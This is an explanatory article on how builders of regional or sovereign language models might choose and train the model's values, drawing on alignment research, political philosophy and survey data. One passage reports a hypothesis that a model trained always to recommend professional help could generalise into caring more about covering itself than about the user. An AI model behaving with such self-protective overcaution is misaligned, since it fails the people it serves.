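# Choosing the values of a language model that serves a regional population

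## What it means to give a language model a population's values

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Most people use one through a chatbot, which answers the questions they type. Many of these questions have no neutral answer. If someone asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, or whether the family should have a say in a cousin's marriage, any answer gives some considerations more weight than others. A regional model is a language model built or adapted to serve one country, region or cultural community, and its builders often promise that it will weigh these considerations in a way that suits its users. To do this, they need a description of what those people value and a way to train the model to reflect it.

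People usually call such a model sovereign when a state or public body controls it. Gordon's *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (2026) sorts the motives for building one by geography. In its account, Europeans want to keep personal data at home, the Middle East and much of Asia are betting on a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. Portugal launched Amália, an open-source model for European Portuguese, in July 2026 (Jungco, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, 2026). In September, Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, presented an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. Qatar is also making its own model, with a stated cultural aim. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) describes the real challenge as getting AI to understand the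 communities it serves.

A country could address concerns about data, industry and security of supply by running an imported model on its own machines, so these concerns have little to do with values. The argument that a country needs its own model to reflect its values comes mostly from people who train such models. Schlag, who co-leads the Swiss public model Apertus, writes in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals." Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for Denmark in *Living constitutions*, arguing that a sovereign model without a deliberate written charter risks falling back on the norms of the big commercial providers. How serious that risk is depends on how a model acquires its values.

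### How a model is made, and where values get in

Developers first train the model to predict text. They gather an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text expresses many values, and so do the choices about which text to keep, even though nobody writes down a value at this stage. For instance, about 60% of the web data behind Apertus is in English, although its developers drew on more than a thousand languages.

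Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions, and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions paired with good answers and train the model to make those answers more likely.

Fine-tuning examples can teach a model values that their compilers may not have intended. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small base models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on one of two popular public datasets and tested them at intervals with 550 questions on contested topics. GPT-4o classed each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. WildChat holds real conversations between people and an older chatbot, and Alpaca holds machine-written tasks meant to teach a model to follow instructions. Neither dataset was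 made to teach a view on immigration. Yet on that topic, WildChat raised one model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. A team that picks a fine-tuning dataset for convenience is therefore also picking values, though the effect may not be the same size in much larger models.

After imitation comes comparison. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the records of their choices make up the preference data. A separate reward model learns to give every answer a score, $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

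$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred; a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The values come from whoever compared the answers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) points out that, in practice, this has meant a small set of paid contractors working under instructions from an even smaller set of employees.

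In 2022 the American company Anthropic tried replacing many of those human judgments with a written list. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary English, which they called a constitution and this reference calls a charter. In the first stage, a model answered requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised and rewrote each answer several times, using a principle drawn at random each time, and was fine-tuned on the final rewrites. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers and a model judge chose between them according to a principle. The researchers then trained a reward model in the usual way on those choices and on human judgments about which answers were helpful.

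Written principles appeal to a regional project because people can read ten of them and argue about them, which they can't do with tens of thousands of comparisons. Bai and colleagues said that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if the principles stay hidden. They admitted that they had picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a wider group should redraft such lists and adapt them to the place where a model is used. Charters have since grown longer, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, published in January 2026, introduces a long document that includes the reasons behind it. The company uses this document at several stages of training, and its model Claude uses it to generate example conversations and rank possible answers.

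Even a deliberate rule can teach a model something its writers didn't intend. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. They think this training might generalise, making the model care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They present this as their current understanding and report no experiment there, but the possibility matters for anyone hoping to localise a model with a few narrow rules.

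The last opportunity comes after training, when a business or ministry that deploys a model can place standing instructions ahead of the user's question. These might name a country or describe its customs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows a deploying business to give the model a new name and personality, restrict its topics or have it decline certain questions, but not to have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Users and retrieved documents also add cultural claims. As *The Culture Within* (2026) notes, these may be outdated, stereotyped or wrong, but models often defer to them anyway.

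### What a model could be aligned to

A model's alignment target is the account of good behaviour that developers train it toward. It may be a charter, a set of survey answers or a body of judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues define the term more strictly, as a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. Their definition is useful because it excludes vague aims. "Respect for family" is not yet a target in their sense, since two people could read the same answer from a model and disagree about whether it showed such respect.

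The kind of thing the target records also matters. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six candidates. Suppose a father asks a model for a letter persuading his grown daughter to leave her job in the capital and come home to care for her grandparents.

1. Instructions. The model does what he tells it to do, and writes the most persuasive letter possible, with an invented illness if that helps. Gabriel's warning is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that.
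2. Expressed intentions. The model does what he means. He presumably wants his daughter home and still speaking to him, so the illness goes. But people can intend harm, or form an intention on bad information.
3. Revealed preferences. The model does what his behaviour shows he prefers. If he always picks the draft that leans hardest on guilt, he gets guilt. Gabriel objects that people choose things that hurt them, have preferences about how others should live, and scale down their wants to fit what life has offered.
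4. Informed preferences. The model does what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, such as how close she is to a promotion. Full information does not remove malice, though, and somebody now has to decide what he would have wanted.
5. Interests. The model does what is objectively good for him, which may be a phone call and no letter. Yet something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, as theft sometimes is.
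6. Values. The model does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society".

The sixth option, values, is where a regional model differs from a merely obedient one. Societies disagree about what a daughter owes her grandparents and what a father owes to her plans, and so do members of the same family. Gabriel leans toward values, partly because principles can make room for the other five options and partly because shared moral beliefs help a community cooperate. He adds that in practice a developer can align a model only with people's *beliefs* about value, which leaves open whose beliefs to use and who chooses them.

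Much of the data that developers collect records preferences, which belong further up the list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that existing efforts rely heavily on preferences, although these may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are especially awkward when a model is meant to reflect a region's values. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on how people with little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation. A group that has gone without schooling for generations may express only a modest wish for it in a survey, and a model trained on those answers could advise the group's daughters to treat schooling as a low priority.

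### Knowing a custom and weighing it

Developers can also mistake knowledge of a culture for its values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both for India. One knowledge question asks which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). Another describes a guest who eats with her left hand at a friend's house and asks whether this was acceptable, which requires the model to apply a custom as well as recall it. The values questions came from large opinion surveys and have no factually correct answer. If a left-handed woman asks whether to make her son switch hands at his grandmother's table, a model needs to know the custom and weigh it against the boy's comfort.

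Knowing more about a culture doesn't seem to give a model that culture's values, or even make its answers more respectful. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) scored models on their knowledge of local customs and on how respectful their answers were to people who keep them. Knowledge scores varied much less than respect scores, and countries with better knowledge scores did not get correspondingly more respectful answers. Fluency in a local language is an even weaker sign of local values. The Indian models that Agarwal and colleagues tested were built for Indian languages, but they were closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion. So a regional model can answer questions about local facts correctly in the local language without showing what its values are.

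### What people think and what the model ought to do

Suppose 70% of a country's adults say in a survey that it is acceptable for a landlord to turn away tenants of another religion, but the country's constitution forbids it. A landlord asks the model to help him write an advertisement that will keep such tenants away.

A descriptive target is what the population in fact thinks or does. A model trained on the survey to follow the majority would help the landlord every time, because most people approve. If its makers wanted it to reproduce the spread of opinion, it would help him in about seven conversations out of ten. A normative target is how the model ought to behave, on grounds the population could accept. Under this target, the makers might cite the constitution, which the same 70% may well endorse as a whole, and have the model decline and explain why. The two targets differ when the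 model has to advise or act, but under both, the right answer to a sociologist who asks what people in the country think about such landlords is 70%.

Surveys alone cannot establish which values a model should follow. Gabriel bases this on the distinction between facts and values. People can be mistaken, so a record of what they believe does not settle what anyone should do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the point to training data, where comparisons between answers record only which ones people chose, however many comparisons are collected. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the data must be combined with a moral premise. A builder who says "we follow the majority, because it is their country" has supplied such a premise, and others can attack or defend it. They cannot easily do so when nobody states the premise. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026)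 finds this omission common in the research literature, where authors often leave targets and populations implicit or treat them as interchangeable.

Post-training appears to push models toward the normative side. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that real people had made in games such as bargaining and persuasion. In games with repeated rounds, where people bluff and retaliate, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, where people stay closer to the textbook solution, the post-trained versions predicted better by about four to one. The paper's explanation is that post-training shifts a model toward the behaviour people endorse and away from the behaviour they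 show. Games differ from questions of religion and housing, but the result is a reason for caution about using a finished chatbot as a stand-in for the population when drawing up a descriptive target.

### From a population to a tested model

Settling what the model should tell the landlord takes several decisions, each of which narrows the later ones. Someone first has to define the population as citizens, all residents, or speakers of the language wherever they live. The tenants he wants to avoid could be a tiny share of one of these groups and a fifth of another. The next decision is what evidence to use, and here a poll and the constitution conflict. Then a ministry, a university laboratory or a panel of citizens has to write the target, which requires a rule for combining the views of the 70% and the 30%. Under that rule, the 30% might have no influence, receive a share of the answers,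 or hold a veto on matters of basic rights. Klingefjord and colleagues call these stages eliciting and reconciling, and put training after them, when the target is turned into example answers, comparisons or a judge's scores. Beltoft and colleagues would add a procedure for revising the target once people's views have changed. Finally, someone has to ask the trained model the landlord's question and check its answer, since training may not fully succeed. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to its charter.

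## Should a model follow the values of the people it serves?

Polling a population and writing its values into a target makes sense only if a model ought to follow local values in the first place. The usual argument that it should has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Populations differ on contested questions of value.
2. No default is neutral, so a model that doesn't follow this population's values follows somebody else's.
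3. People have a claim to shape the things that affect them.
4. So the target should come from the population that the model serves.

Two invented questions help test the argument. A nurse has a job offer abroad, but she is the last unmarried child in her family, and people where she lives expect a daughter in her position to live with her parents. She asks the model whether to take the job. Another user asks whether a wife needs her husband's permission to work, and most people in that user's country say she does.

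### Testing the premises

Populations do differ in their values, but often they differ only in how much weight they give a value they share. Almost everyone thinks a daughter owes her parents something, for example, but people disagree about whether that includes living in their house. Such disagreements can be hard to see when people use the same words. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and whom they covered. Values also change. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, describe cultures as emerging from continuing debate and negotiation within communities. A builder who records the majority's answer to a survey question about wives and work therefore captures opinion only at the time of the survey.

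Some of the best evidence that no default is neutral comes from developers. Peter and Devlin quote a 2022 paper on training with human feedback, in which OpenAI researchers thought it impossible to train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once" and acknowledged that theirs reflected their own preferences and those of their labellers. Even a balanced answer takes a side. If the model gives the nurse an even list of reasons for and against going, it treats the matter as open, which her parents might deny. If it says only that views differ on whether wives need permission, it treats a wife's freedom to work as a matter of opinion.

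Still, even when neither of two defaults is neutral, one can impose more than the other. A model that says "stay" to a daughter who wants to go imposes more on her than a model that leaves the decision to the nurse imposes on a daughter who wants to stay. A model that follows local values also isn't neutral for the locals who disagree with them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that in Anthropic's experiment with a charter that members of the public voted on, the principles most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who rejected them.

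The main moral reason for a model to follow the values of the people it serves is that people have a claim to shape what affects them. Gabriel bases this claim on the danger of domination. Even if a developer had found the true moral theory, evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everyone to accept it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, gives a more practical reason to look to local norms. She argues that shared judgments about acceptable conduct allow human groups to cooperate, so an AI system has to understand those judgments to join a group safely.

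But the people affected are rarely the same as the national population. The permission rule matters a great deal to wives and hardly at all to a widower with no daughters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers might give priority to the people on whom a harm would fall, partly because they tend to know more about it. A claim to a say in something is also different from a claim that the result should match your beliefs. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) points out that a majority can overlook a threat to an interest everyone shares, such as freedom from harassment, when the threat falls mainly on a marginalised group. It argues that people should be able to challenge decisions as well as vote and deliberate on them, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent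 information.

So the premises support giving the population a large part in choosing the model's target values, but they don't justify copying the majority's beliefs into those values.

### The shortcut through relativism

Moral relativism would complete the argument for following the population's values. On this view, actions are right or wrong only by the standards of some culture. If most people in the country think that a wife needs permission, then by the country's standards she does, and there is no further moral truth for the model to get right.

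Moral disagreement between cultures doesn't establish relativism by itself. People once disagreed about whether dirty water spread cholera, and some of them were wrong. A relativist can reply that no experiment settles moral questions the way experiments settled that one. That may be true, but it is a separate argument about the nature of morality, and it doesn't follow from the fact that cultures disagree.

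Even if relativism were true, it wouldn't follow that a developer should adopt local values. In 1972 the British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that the popular version contradicts itself. Its proponents claim that "right" only means right for a given society, then conclude that outsiders must not interfere, which is a rule for every society. A relativist also has to say which culture counts. The nurse belongs to a family, a profession, a generation and perhaps a church, and they may well give her different advice. Relativism also implies that a woman campaigning against the permission rule is mistaken by definition until enough of her neighbours agree.

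The argument for local targets is stronger without relativism. It rests on the principle that people should have a say in what governs them, which applies everywhere. A builder who uses this principle to resist an American company's defaults must also apply it when a wife wants a say in her own working life.

### Rights, and the people who wrote them down

Many people who accept some local variation in a model's values would use human rights to limit it. Gabriel thinks developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices "even if these practices command widespread support". Human rights appeal to him as a source of these constraints because people support them for different reasons. Some believe that life is sacred, others see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others see them as a tested way to reduce harm. He cites justifications from African,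 Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which several charters draw on, is relevant to both test questions. It includes a right to leave one's country, free choice of employment, and equal rights for spouses during marriage.

The reply is that rights documents have authors and traditions too. The United Nations had only 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and colonial powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia. Eight states abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which did so partly because of the article on equality in marriage, the one that matters most to the wife. But Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng-chun Chang of China were among the leading drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings".

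A principle isn't wrong just because particular people wrote it. Particular people also established customs, and particular people benefit from them. It matters more whether people elsewhere can accept the principle for their own reasons, and that varies with the right. According to Gabriel, rights against interference have wide support but leave most questions unanswered, while rights to goods and services would give a model more guidance but have less support. He adds that human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so somebody has to work out what they require of a chatbot. That takes judgment, which gives whoever interprets the list of rights some of the power the list was supposed to limit. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial portion of the comparisons used for training, the stated principles conflict or don't favour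 either answer.

Following local values also raises the problem of who gets to define them. In the 1990s, several Asian governments argued that their region put order ahead of individual liberty. Sen (1997) disputed this claim in *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He quoted a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, who said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". To counter such claims, Sen pointed out that the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious tolerance in the sixteenth century, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. A year later, he wrote on the Indian news site Rediff that both Western and non-Western traditions include writing for and against the ideas behind human rights. Martin, in *Asian Values, American Priorities*, reports Sen's view that the rulers' picture of Asia was a warped reaction to Western claims of superiority.

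For a model builder, a ministry's description of the national character is evidence of what the ministry thinks. Sen's argument is weaker against a survey. He shows that a region hasn't always and everywhere prized obedience, but survey respondents who say a wife needs permission may still be sincere.

### Who speaks inside the group

Within families and minority groups, some members hold power over others. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defended rights for minority cultures in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), arguing that people need a secure culture to have meaningful choices. He distinguished external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members may do. He supported many protections and opposed most restrictions. A regional model acts as a protection when it spares a small language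 community from depending on foreign norms, but as a restriction when it tells women in that community to consult their husbands before making decisions.

Okin (1997), in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, thought that this distinction missed many of the restrictions on women, because they are often informal and imposed at home. In France in the 1980s, she wrote, people argued bitterly in public over whether schoolgirls from North African families could wear headscarves, but few asked immigrant wives about polygamy, which many of them found unbearable. Okin saw a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving cultural groups. Reviewing the book that grew out of the essay, Times Higher Education said she worried that group rights strengthen the group's elite. A regional project could repeat the mistake by consulting only community leaders, or by interviewing one person per household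 and letting the husband answer.

It helps to ask wives whether they should need their husbands' permission to work, but people adapt their values to what life allows. Zhang and Lu argue that inequality shapes preferences, so a developer can't treat them as neutral inputs. A woman who has never met a wife who worked without permission may sincerely believe that wives should need it. But a developer who discounts her answer is replacing her judgment with their own. To be consistent, the developer would also have to doubt a nurse's wish to emigrate, since low wages at home and a recruiter's brochure may have influenced it.

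It seems fairer to look for signs that an answer depends on the constraint, such as whether women answer differently when no relative is listening, or whether their views change as more of their neighbours take jobs. Another test is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies it to choosing principles for AI. People who didn't know whether they would be the husband or the wife might like the permission rule less. But the veil only removes self-interest, so someone who believes that God put husbands in charge could still choose the rule.

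### Four ways to keep local values and a limit

**Overlapping consensus.** Rawls argued that people with incompatible beliefs could agree on principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. They could then share institutions without one group imposing its creed on the rest. For example, a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist with different views of marriage can agree that nobody may force another person to marry. Gabriel applies this idea to AI. A model could follow the principles of justice that its own society endorses in this way, and he allows that a non-liberal society may also have such a consensus. He doesn't think domestic principles are enough, partly because some are oppressive and partly because groups of decent people with different moralities come into conflict. A model may also be hard to confine to one country, so he looks for a global consensus as well.

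Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that a model should follow principles that come out of a fair process. They say that familiar aims, such as following the user's intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't justify the model's conduct to the people it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* takes a similar approach and names the parties as the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can fail by favouring society at the user's expense, or the user at society's. It is difficult to find a process that deserves the authority to set these principles. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written charters, and concluded that none of them gives a morally controversial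 answer enough justification or political legitimacy.

**Norms for each role.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the target at all. The technical case for doing so goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if everyone's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, the system's do too, and the system respects unanimous preferences, then it must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities:

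$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is the utility of outcome $x$ to person $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that person receives. With equal weights, the permission rule could raise total utility. If it lowers one wife's utility by 5 units and raises that of each of 1,000 neighbours by 0.01, the total goes up by 5. A careful follower of Harsanyi might exclude the neighbours' pleasure, since it isn't about their own welfare, but a survey wouldn't distinguish it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that comparing one person's gain with another's loss needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. They would use people's stated preferences as information about their values, and align each system with norms suited to its role. The system's makers should be able to justify those norms to every stakeholder, on grounds that none could reasonably reject. In their example,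 most users would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might still get a veto. Where people can't agree and outsiders would suffer little harm, each party can run its own system.

**Fixed rights with local values above them.** A two-layer target has a fixed list of rights that no local majority can change, and leaves everything else to the population. This is stricter than the approach of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, in which users choose within "broad bounds set by society", because a society could include in its bounds the rule that wives need permission to work. Builders also have to decide what goes in the local layer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a case for law, as a society's best attempt to settle its disagreements through a public procedure. Hadfield prefers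 living norms, since she thinks static documents are insufficient. The choice between law and norms matters where, for example, the law lets wives work freely but their neighbours disapprove.

### The nurse's decision

A model that copied the majority's values would tell the nurse to stay. All four compromises leave the decision to her, but they differ in what the model may say while she decides.

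Under an overlapping consensus, the shared principles would include her freedom to leave but not a view on whether a good daughter would use it, so the model wouldn't judge that question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard and remains agnostic about which option is best. Such an assistant would help her find out about the contract, the visa and who could look after her parents if they fell ill. If she said her duty to them came first, it would help her act on that.

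Treating claims fairly means considering the parents, who aren't users but will live with the result. The model could reasonably raise their need for care, but pressing her to stay so that the state can save money on care homes would favour society at her expense.

Only the two-layer target could readily lead the model to recommend that she stay. The floor protects her right to go, but the local content might include a duty to parents strong enough to tip the advice. Defenders of this target can argue that refusing to advise is itself a foreign custom, since any aunt would tell her what to do. This is a fair objection to treating agnosticism as neutral. But the nurse probably already has aunts to advise her, and a model, unlike an aunt, could give the same advice to every daughter in the country. That seems a good reason for a model to describe the duty fully and be slow to give a verdict.

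### The husband's permission

All of these positions allow the model to report that most people in the country think a wife needs permission, and to explain what the law requires. They differ on whether the model should tell a wife that she needs permission.

If the target is the majority's values, the answer is yes. Kymlicka's distinction between internal restrictions and external protections points to no, because the rule restricts a group's own members. With a two-layer target, the answer is no if the floor includes equality in marriage. If the floor covers only violence and slavery, the answer depends on the local layer, where custom supports yes and the law may support either answer.

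On Rawls's account, the answer depends on whether the society is liberal. In a liberal society, a model shouldn't adopt a majority's view that a husband may veto his wife's job, because a majority isn't a consensus and the wives who object have been outvoted. Rawls asked less of non-liberal societies. He expected them to respect urgent rights, including freedom from slavery and protection from massacre, but these rights don't clearly rule out such a veto.

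For Gabriel and Keeling, much depends on whether wives had an equal part in the process. If they did and the process still produced the rule, a defender of the view would have to accept the rule or, in effect, adopt a floor by appealing to rights that the process can't override.

The answer is a firmer no under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test, because a wife can reasonably reject a rule that puts her income under another adult's control. The assistant's role still matters. An assistant that a religious court runs to explain its own law could accurately say that this law requires permission, but a general assistant that a ministry offers to every citizen shouldn't present the rule as a wife's obligation.

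Tests based on agreement also depend on where the bargaining starts. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system could approximate the agreement that the affected parties would reach. One version looks for the arrangement $x$ with the largest product of everyone's gains, measured against what each would have without an agreement:

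$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Suppose a wife values working freely at 10, working with permission at 6, and not working at 0. If she starts out free to work, she loses 4 under the permission rule and has no reason to agree to it. If she starts out barred from working, she gains 6 under the same rule, and it seems a reasonable bargain. The formula doesn't determine which starting point is right. Someone has to decide first whether she already has the right to work freely, which is the question the user asked.

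A model that says a wife doesn't need her husband's permission to work should still account for the custom of asking him. If she takes a job without asking, her husband may be furious and her in-laws may stop helping with the children. A useful answer would tell her that the decision is hers, explain the law, and help her think about how to raise the subject at home.

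## Who counts as the population, and what shows its values

A model can tell a wife how her neighbours see the permission rule only if its builders have a record of what those neighbours think. The builders must decide whose answers to include and what kind to collect.

### Citizens, residents, speakers and members

The target population can be a country's citizens, its residents, speakers of its language or members of a cultural community. The choice can determine whether a view has majority support. Suppose a country has 8 million citizens living at home, 1 million citizens abroad and 2 million foreign residents. Half of the citizens at home think an unmarried daughter should live with her ageing parents, as do 70% of those abroad and 30% of the foreign residents. This view then has the support of 52% of citizens but only 46% of residents.

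Counting citizens suits a model that a parliament pays for, since citizens can vote out the people who chose its values. But it excludes a care worker who has lived in the country for fifteen years and uses the ministry's chatbot to renew her permit, and it includes an emigrant's grandson who holds the passport but has never visited. Counting residents includes the care worker and excludes the grandson. It also fits better with the idea that people should shape what affects them, because residents will probably use the model most and live with its advice. But emigrants lose their say, including those who still pay for a parent's care at home.

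Surveys of residents also leave some people out. The European Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes, covers people aged 15 and over who live in private households. It therefore excludes people in care homes, who have an interest in what a model says about moving a parent into one.

A population defined by language doesn't follow national borders. A model for Swedish speakers would serve the Swedish-speaking minority in Finland, about one Finn in twenty, but not a resident of Sweden who speaks only Somali. Language can also narrow a population that builders meant to define by country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed national samples in five countries and matched the Indian sample to the population by age, gender, education and region. But the Indian survey was available only in Hindi and English, so an Indian who reads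 only Tamil couldn't take part.

Membership of a culture is the hardest to check. To build the Re3Culture dataset for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The paper's headline figure is more than 700 participants, and its detailed count is 924. Participants had to have a lasting tie to the community, judged by their nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and the culture they identified with, taken together. This test excludes recent arrivals and people with a passport but no other connection. It might also exclude people with ties to two communities, such as Korean citizens whose families have lived in Japan for generations and who speak Japanese at home.

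Some datasets use country of birth, which can turn a study of a country into a study of its emigrants. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. According to Yao and colleagues, those people lived in only 38 countries. So at least 37 of the birth countries are represented in PRISM only by emigrants. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM to compare how well models serve different countries, and grouped people by country of birth.

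A project can collect data before choosing a definition of the population. If it records each respondent's citizenship, residence, languages and sense of belonging, it can compare the results under each definition. In the imagined country, a majority would support the daughter's duty only if emigrants were counted and foreigners weren't.

### Disagreement inside the line

Wherever a project draws the line, the people inside it will disagree. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied this with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, who answered in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 of its questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model answered every question 20 times, in English, and the researchers took its most common answer. They then scored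 how close person $p$ came to model $m$ on question $q$:

$$A_{p,m,q} = 1 - \frac{|a_{p,q} - a_{m,q}|}{R_q}$$

$a_{p,q}$ and $a_{m,q}$ are the respondent's and the model's answers, written as numbers, and $R_q$ is the number of options. If a respondent picks 2 and the model picks 4 on a five-option question, the score is 0.6. A respondent's overall score is the average across the questions that all ten models answered.

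The table shows some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models.

| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |
| People with a Western migration background | People with a non-Western one | 0.007 |

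On a five-option question, a gap of 0.09 means the average Bulgarian was a little under half a step further from the models than the average Swede. The gaps between social groups were all smaller, but they mostly ran in one direction. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were closer to the models, while religious people were further away.

The gaps between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, including similar shares of graduates, farmers and Muslims. They also tried to predict individual scores. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, 15 social characteristics together explained a similar amount, and country and characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%. Most of the variation was therefore between people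 who lived in the same country and had similar backgrounds.

How much country mattered also depended on what the researchers counted as a value. Their full set of questions included practical matters such as climate policy and trust in the European Parliament. When they used only 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or adventure, country explained much less for most of the models. A team will therefore tend to find differences between countries if it asks about policy, but may find mostly differences of age, faith and class if it asks about personal values.

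The scores measure people's distance from a model, though, not from each other. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a respondent who answers 1 and another who answers 5 get the same score, even though their answers are at opposite ends of the scale. So the small gap between migrant groups doesn't show that they have the same values. The figures are better evidence of whom the current models suit than of how divided each country is. They still help identify the people a regional project should be sure to include, starting with the poor, the religious and those who left school early.

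### What general questions can show

Suppose a shop owner asks a model whether to hire her nephew or a stranger with better references. A team that wants to know what other people in her country would say could start with an existing values survey. The European Social Survey, for example, includes a questionnaire from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted values into ten broad types, including security, tradition and self-direction. The questionnaire describes different people, such as someone who thinks everyone should have equal opportunities or someone devoted to those close to them, and asks respondents how much each one is like them.

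Surveys like this have large samples, careful recruitment and decades of earlier results to compare with. They could show that most people in the shop owner's country prize both loyalty and equal opportunity. But these two values conflict in the nephew's case, and knowing that people hold both doesn't tell us which should take priority.

Yao and colleagues tested how much a general questionnaire reveals about people's values in particular situations. Participants filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and later ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. When the researchers compared pairs of values from each situation, the order matched the questionnaire about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The real link may be somewhat stronger, because a language model translated the participants' own value labels into Schwartz's ten types, and its mistakes would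 push the result towards chance.

The order of people's values also changed with the subject. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of the total). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A charter that describes this population as valuing conformity could therefore be accurate about traffic rules but badly wrong about careers.

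### What people's choices between answers can show

Preference data are another possible source of evidence. In PRISM, participants started a conversation on a subject of their choice, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Kirk and colleagues asked for some conversations about the participants' own values and some about subjects that divide their communities. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

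Ratings come from realistic use, and developers can train on them directly, but they may not show why people prefer a reply. People who prefer the reply that tells the shop owner to hire her nephew may agree with it about family, or they may like its practical tip about putting the terms in writing.

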